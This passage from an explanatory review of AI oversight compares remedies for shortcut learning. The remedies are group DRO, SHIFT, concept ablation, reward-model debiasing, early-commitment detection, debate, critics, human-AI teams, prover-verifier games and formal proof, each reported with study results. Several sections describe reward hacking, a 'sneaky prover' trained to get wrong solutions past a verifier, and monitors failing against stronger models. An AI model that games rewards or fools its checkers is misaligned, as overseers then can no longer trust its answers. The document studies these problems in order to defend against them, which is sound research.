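Faulty answer keys may explain some of the similarity between strong models' mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to share a mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes. The comparison also predates the models of 2026 and covers only multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a judge less similar to a model without making the judge less capable, and nobody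 has a good way to do that.

Differences between the overseer and the model it oversees can be useful even when the overseer is weaker. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones that had specialised in the task. On average, the strong models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weak models' 79.2%. The gains were largest on tasks where the weak and strong models initially made different mistakes, although much of that relationship disappeared after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

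### Seeing a cue and relying on it

An AI overseer might share a model's unusual ability and notice what people miss, but it might also share the model's shortcut and approve its errors. The pneumonia networks that used the hospital as a cue show how both could be true of one overseer. A second network could learn to identify the hospital, but if it had also learned to diagnose pneumonia from the same uneven data, it would probably use the hospital as a cue too and confirm the first network's mistakes. Its ability to identify the hospital would help only if somebody asked it about the hospital or tested whether its diagnosis changed with the hospital.

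Agreement between the two networks can't distinguish these cases, since they would also agree if both were reading the lungs correctly. Goel and colleagues could tell shared mistakes from shared knowledge because they had an answer key. Where people can't write one, as in the cases discussed in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an overseer can't directly calculate how strongly a second model's agreement suggests that an answer is right.

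## Trials of countermeasures

When nobody knows the correct answers, agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. Researchers have therefore also tried to stop models from relying on unwanted cues and to make their answers easier to check. These methods differ most in how much the overseer must already know about the problem.

### Training against a known shortcut

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss, and a cue that misleads on only a few examples hardly affects an average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead concentrates on whichever group of examples the network does worst on. With θ for the network's weights and g for a group, it looks for

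min over θ of max over g of E[loss | g]

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on pictures they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. The network had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds made four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

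The made-up losses below show how the two training methods choose between rules when the background misleads on 5 pictures out of 100.

| Rule | Loss on the 95 | Loss on the 5 | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 0.1 | 3 | 0.245 | 3 |
| Go by the bird | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Go by the background and memorise the exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first two rules, ordinary training would select the background rule (0.245 against 0.3) and group DRO would select the bird rule (0.3 against 3). But both methods would select the third rule over either of these, and it fails on any new picture of a waterbird on land. Large networks can easily memorise as much as the third rule requires, so Sagawa and colleagues also had to make memorising harder, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping the training early.

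They repeated the experiment on two other tasks. One was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The other was the MultiNLI test of sentence pairs, where words like "never" are a cue that the sentences contradict each other. The table gives results on new examples from the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
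|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The bird network with 6.7% accuracy in its worst group had an average accuracy of 93.8%, so the failure barely showed in the average. Group DRO reduced average accuracy by one to three points compared with ordinary training stopped at the same stage, and by 4.1 points on the bird pictures compared with a fully trained ordinary network.

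What a network learns from a small group of examples also carries over poorly to new ones. In one bird network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training gives the small group more weight. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures by 5.1 points.

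All of this requires somebody to record which group each training example belongs to. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO reached 83% on the rare bird groups with complete labels. With incomplete labels it reached about 44%, worse than the 60% from ordinary training, while a method designed for incomplete labels reached about 65%. Researchers can also use another model to predict the missing labels, such as whether an image's background is land or water, but they must first think of labelling backgrounds.

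The number of groups also doubles with each added yes-or-no cue, so two possible answers and k cues make 2 × 2^k groups. With ten cues, there would be 2,048 groups, and the 4,795 bird pictures would provide an average of about two examples for each. Group DRO therefore suits a few known cues better than an unknown number of cues in a large language model.

### Removing a cue from inside the model

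*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) deals with a harder case, in which the training data has no exceptions. Marks and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a training set in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The labels don't show whether the classifier should go by profession or gender. Overseers face the same difficulty when they reward a model for answers they approve of and every approved answer in the training data is also correct.

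SHIFT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method has four steps.

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person look at each one, using passages of text that activate it strongly.
3. Switch off the features that the person considers irrelevant to the task.
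4. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

The classifier used 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often its answers followed gender, where 50% means it ignored gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Followed gender | Worst group correct |
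|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 features most responsible for the gender cue and switched those off instead. Overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. Choosing features by human judgement therefore worked at least as well as choosing them with balanced data, which would be unavailable in a real case of this kind.

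The test turned out to be easy, however. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. A classifier trained on the remaining text was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with more training. When the classifier read from the same layer of the network that Marks and colleagues used, it was 86.5% accurate overall. Switching off ten features tied to single words also achieved most of SHIFT's improvement. The Bias in Bios experiment therefore doesn't show that SHIFT can remove a cue more complicated than a word.

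Deleting words works only if someone already suspects that gender is the cue, while SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. This trial hardly tested that advantage, because the researchers had chosen the biographies for their gender cue. Developers of feature-finding tools have since made the task a standard test, which *Aligned Training* (2026) uses to compare sparse autoencoders.

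SHIFT also depends on a person recognising a feature as unwanted, so it is least reliable for the cues that people find hardest to see. A feature that responds to "she" is easy to recognise, but one that responds to traces of image compression might look like noise, and the person could leave it in. They could also switch off a useful feature because they don't understand it.

### Keeping a concept out of training

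Developers can try to prevent a model from learning a cue, instead of removing it afterwards. In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the internal representation of an unwanted concept while the model trains, so training can't improve the model's score by using that concept.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) find out before training what the data would teach a model. Developers often train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Bhalla and colleagues compare the features active in each answer, group the differences, and show a person a description of each group.

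They tried this on Dolci, a public set of such pairs, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed, and 58% of the variation in changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. The comparison also showed that some pairs rewarded answers that went along with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. A person reading pairs at random could easily miss such a pattern, because many of the groups of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

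To keep a concept out, the simplest way is to subtract it from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. In theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a flattering answer has r = 5 and s = 3, a plain one has r = 4.5 and s = 0.5, and β is 0.5. Without the correction, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by e¹, or about 2.7. With λ = 0.5, the corrected rewards are 3.5 and 4.25, and training multiplies the odds by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

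Bhalla and colleagues also tried deleting the words or examples that express the concept, and shifting the model's activations towards the concept during training so that the model is less likely to learn it. A fourth method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that request, and shows less of it when the request is removed.

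To test these methods, the researchers planted habits by altering 5% of the training data. One habit was bringing goblins into the conversation, which the model did in half of its answers on one set of prompts. All four methods could reduce planted habits substantially, but deleting words worked less well for diffuse habits such as cheerfulness. The researchers knew what they had planted, whereas in ordinary use somebody has to read the list of concepts and decide which ones the model shouldn't learn.

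### Correcting the reward model

The reward model used in RLHF can also rely on shortcuts, such as a preference for neat formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain text. They found the ten features that responded most consistently to the formatting and switched them off. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the hardest part of a standard test, where style favours the worse answer.

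Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, work with a list of suspect attributes, including length, confidence and flattery. For each new set of answers, their program picks the attributes that affect the scores most. It then edits the last step of the reward model, in which a list of weights w turns internal activity into a score:

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

C is the direction in which internal activity shifts as the attribute increases. Suppose a reward model computes 2 × correctness + 1 × length, and longer answers tend to be more correct, so C is (0.5, 1). With λ = 1, the formula becomes 1.2 × correctness − 0.6 × length. Scores no longer rise with length overall, but the model gives less weight to correctness and scores a long answer lower than an equally correct short one. Liu and colleagues limit this damage by choosing λ so that accuracy on ordinary answers falls by no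 more than a set amount.

Their method raised the average accuracy of five reward models on the same hard test from 52.5% to 60.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the corrected models were still poor judges when style and quality conflicted. Both methods also require someone to name the attributes beforehand. A program can choose among the named attributes but can't add one that nobody has thought of.

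Others have applied a similar correction to the model being trained or used. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) computes a direction of internal activity associated with reward hacking in programming tasks, then pushes the model away from it. This also reduced reward hacking on 400 examples unrelated to code, although some of those tests used directions fitted to the new task. In short-story writing, pushing the model in the reward-hacking direction increased lying, while pushing it away had a smaller effect on honesty. The method needs examples of hacking that people have already caught.

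### Detecting early commitment to an answer

A model that takes a shortcut may settle on its answer long before its written reasoning gets there. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this as a warning sign that doesn't depend on knowing the shortcut. They cut off the chain of thought after each step, make the model answer immediately, and measure how spread out its probabilities for the next token are, using the entropy

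H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the model gives four tokens equal probability, the entropy H is 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. In an honest solution, entropy should start high and fall as the steps narrow down the answer. If the model has taken the answer from a hint, entropy should be low from the start.

The researchers tested three kinds of shortcut in small models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one, the prompt included a statement that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct. In another, the answer appeared in the prompt without comment, for example as the number of the question. In the third, the scoring program used in training had a flaw, such as accepting any multiple of 5. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the flaw.

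The table compares their method with GPT-4o, which checked the written reasoning for signs of cheating. The scores are F1 for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are right and R is the share of shortcuts that set off an alarm.

| Shortcut | Mathematics, GPT-4o | Mathematics, early commitment | Code, GPT-4o | Code, early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.627 | 0.633 |
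| Unexplained answer in prompt | 0.622 | 0.904 | 0.384 | 0.748 |
| Flawed scoring | 0.602 | 0.906 | 0.522 | 0.796 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples of shortcuts to set its alarm threshold but made no such adjustment to GPT-4o's verdicts. An overseer facing an unknown shortcut would have no labelled examples for setting the threshold. The method also did worse on code, where answers are long and the first token is less informative about the rest.

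Early confidence can also have an innocent cause. A model, like a person, knows the answer to 7 × 8 before writing anything. The mathematics part of this experiment excluded most such cases by using only questions that were hard for a small model. But a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can solve 40-minute contest problems without written working, could be sure of an answer from the first line because it had already worked it out. Early confidence is therefore likely to become a less useful warning sign as models get better at mental calculation.

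### Limiting what the model can use

If a model has an ability that its overseers lack, developers could remove the ability or hide the information the ability depends on. Hiding information worked when pronouns were deleted from the biographies, because a short list of words carried nearly all of the information about gender.

Most cues are harder to isolate. Covering the metal marker in a chest X-ray doesn't hide which hospital took it, since a network can identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. Removing the authors' names from a paper doesn't hide who wrote it from a model that can match the abstract to a research group. To hide a cue, the overseer has to know every other feature that reveals it, and may not be able to see some of them.

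Oh and Linzen want to limit models for a different reason. They need models that predict text as readers do, so that psychologists can use them to study reading. They suggest training on far less text, as in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that allows at most 100 million words. Entrants have shown that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from that amount. Nobody yet knows whether training on so little text also brings the model's memory down to a human level.

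One proposal for limiting a model's memory of the current text is to make earlier words fade or interfere with one another. Another is to return to recurrent networks, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary. Such a network can't look up a sentence from 30,000 words ago unless the summary kept it.

Some proposed countermeasures would make a model's answers look more human without removing any of its knowledge. One is to flatten its probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. If a model gives "Tupelo" 90% as Elvis Presley's birthplace, and "Memphis" and "Nashville" 5% each, setting T = 2 changes these to about 68%, 16% and 16%. That may suit a study of reading times, but the model's knowledge is unchanged, and anyone can undo the flattening. Only limits on what the model learns or receives would help with oversight.

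Those limits make a model less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from what it remembers. A model limited to the last few pages of a lease can't detect that page 180 cancels a right granted on page 40. Oh and Linzen themselves say that superhuman prediction is harmless or even desirable in many applications, and few developers would give it up to make oversight easier.

A limit makes more sense where the hidden information has no proper use in the task. A model that marks essays doesn't need the writers' names, and a model that screens job applications doesn't need the applicants' photographs.

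### Critics and debates

Another approach is to help the overseer rather than change the model. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. For naturally occurring errors in a model's code, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also found more bugs than the paid reviewers did, but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

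A critic helps when its criticisms are easier to check than the work itself. A reviewer who would never have noticed that a program fails on an empty list can confirm it in seconds once told. But if the critic says a scan shows a tumour in a pattern too faint for people to see, the doctor is no better off.

In the version of debate that *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes, two models read a text and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge sees only the transcript of their debate. Debate should help because each model has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. For example, if one quotes the clause on page 40 of the lease but omits the one on page 180, the other can quote the omitted clause.

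Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate using questions about short stories. A program checked whether the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Debate seems to have helped mainly because the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When Khan and colleagues gave the judge and debaters the same information, debate didn't help, even though the debaters (GPT-4) were better at reasoning than the judge (Claude 2). These models are now very old, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

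Later work with AI judges had similar results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no advantage for debate over consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. It suggests that debate works best when it supplies missing information, and less well when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This explanation is tentative because the study didn't vary how much the judge knew. People in groups that included AI judges were not significantly more accurate than people who discussed the question only with each other.

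In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate was little better than asking the judge directly when the judge and debaters had the same information. Debate could make the judge less accurate if the debaters were much stronger, so a moderate gap in ability may be best.

Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure the effect of that gap in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They rated models with Elo scores, as in chess, where the weaker player's expected share of the points is

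1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. But the same gap in general ability affects some kinds of oversight more than others. One study estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker in general ability would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in code. These estimates take into account oversight in stages, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one. They come from games between language models, so they are better evidence that the type of task matters than of how often a real overseer would succeed.

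Debate helps more with some superhuman abilities than with others. A model that has read and remembered a million pages can quote the relevant page for a person to read. But a network that detects race in an X-ray from faint differences across the whole image has no similar piece of evidence to show a person.

### Teams of people and AI

People and AI could also share the judging, with each handling the questions it does better on. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with over 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini. The questions covered factual knowledge, long texts and spotting deception. A program sent each question to the people or the model according to how confident each was.

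| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best combination | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect sorting would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The sorting was far from perfect because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

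On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong and they needed the help more, and that smaller gain could be chance. Many of them seem to have adopted the model's suggestion instead of checking it.

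The researchers also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This helped with long texts, but none of the answers on the deception tasks were right. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model asked people about the gardening advice in it, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added much more. On one deception task, people scored slightly higher than the model, 83.3% to 81.7%. They noticed attempts at manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. Combining the two may therefore help, but an overseer would need a better sign of the model's errors than its stated confidence.

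### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

A model can also learn to produce answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to do this for grade-school mathematics with a three-player prover-verifier game.

- The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
- The helpful prover earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
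- The sneaky prover earns its reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses and the verifier learns to overcome them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that convince a more careful verifier. Although the training had used only the small model as a checker, people with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

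This is the reverse of Wen and colleagues' result, in which training made a model's programs harder to check. The main difference is that the verifier in the prover-verifier game learns from solutions already marked right or wrong, so the method can't start on questions that nobody can answer. Developers have to train the model on easier questions and hope that it still writes checkable solutions to harder ones.

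The helpful prover's answers were clearer but also less accurate than those of a model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. A developer might avoid much of it by having one model find the answer and another rewrite it for the reader, but the reader would then learn even less from the rewritten steps about how the first model found the answer.

An overseer may be able to check an answer without knowing how the model found it. Someone who can't find the factors of 8,633 can still multiply 89 by 97. The multiplication is equally good evidence whether the model remembered the factors, guessed them or used a method no person knows.

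Formal proof extends this to long arguments. Someone writes the claim in a precise language, the model writes a proof in the same language, and a small, simple program checks that each step follows from the rules. Unless the program has a bug, a stronger model is no more able to get an invalid proof past it than a weaker one. Of the remedies covered here, formal proof depends least on how the model reached its answer.

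When an overseer asks for a proof, the hard part becomes stating what must be proved. Suppose an overseer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The overseer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. People know how to state the requirements for sorting, but nobody has a formal statement that captures what they mean by "this plan is safe" or "this patient has pneumonia".

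Checking a model's proofs also doesn't reveal its other abilities. An overseer who accepts a thousand checked proofs knows that the theorems are true, but not whether the model has learned to recognise tests or find security holes.

### What the overseer has to know first

The pneumonia network that used the hospital as a cue is a useful case for comparing the countermeasures. None of these trials used that network, so the last column of the table is a judgement about what would probably happen.

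| Remedy | What the overseer needs beforehand | The pneumonia network |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The cue, and a label for it on each example | Could correct for the hospital, but not for an unsuspected difference between departments |
| Removing features | The ability to recognise the cue when it appears | Might find the metal marker, but miss traces of image compression |
| Early commitment | Examples of shortcuts, to set the alarm | Doesn't apply, because the network writes no reasoning |
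| Hiding the cue | The cue and everything that gives it away | Covering the marker would leave the rest of the image |
| Debate or a critic | Enough knowledge to check a specific piece of evidence | Could help if a model pointed out something visible |
| Teams of people and AI | A way to tell when the AI is wrong | Could help if doctors knew which diagnoses to recheck |
| Prover-verifier game | An answer key for the training questions | Would need confirmed diagnoses and reasons that a doctor could check |
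| Formal proof | An exact statement of what counts as right | Doesn't apply, because nobody can state the diagnosis formally |

Some of these remedies could provide information that others need. A person inspecting features might notice one that responds to the hospital's marker, and developers could then label every X-ray by hospital and use group DRO. If the feature looked like noise to that person, developers would still need X-rays from a hospital outside the training data to discover the problem.
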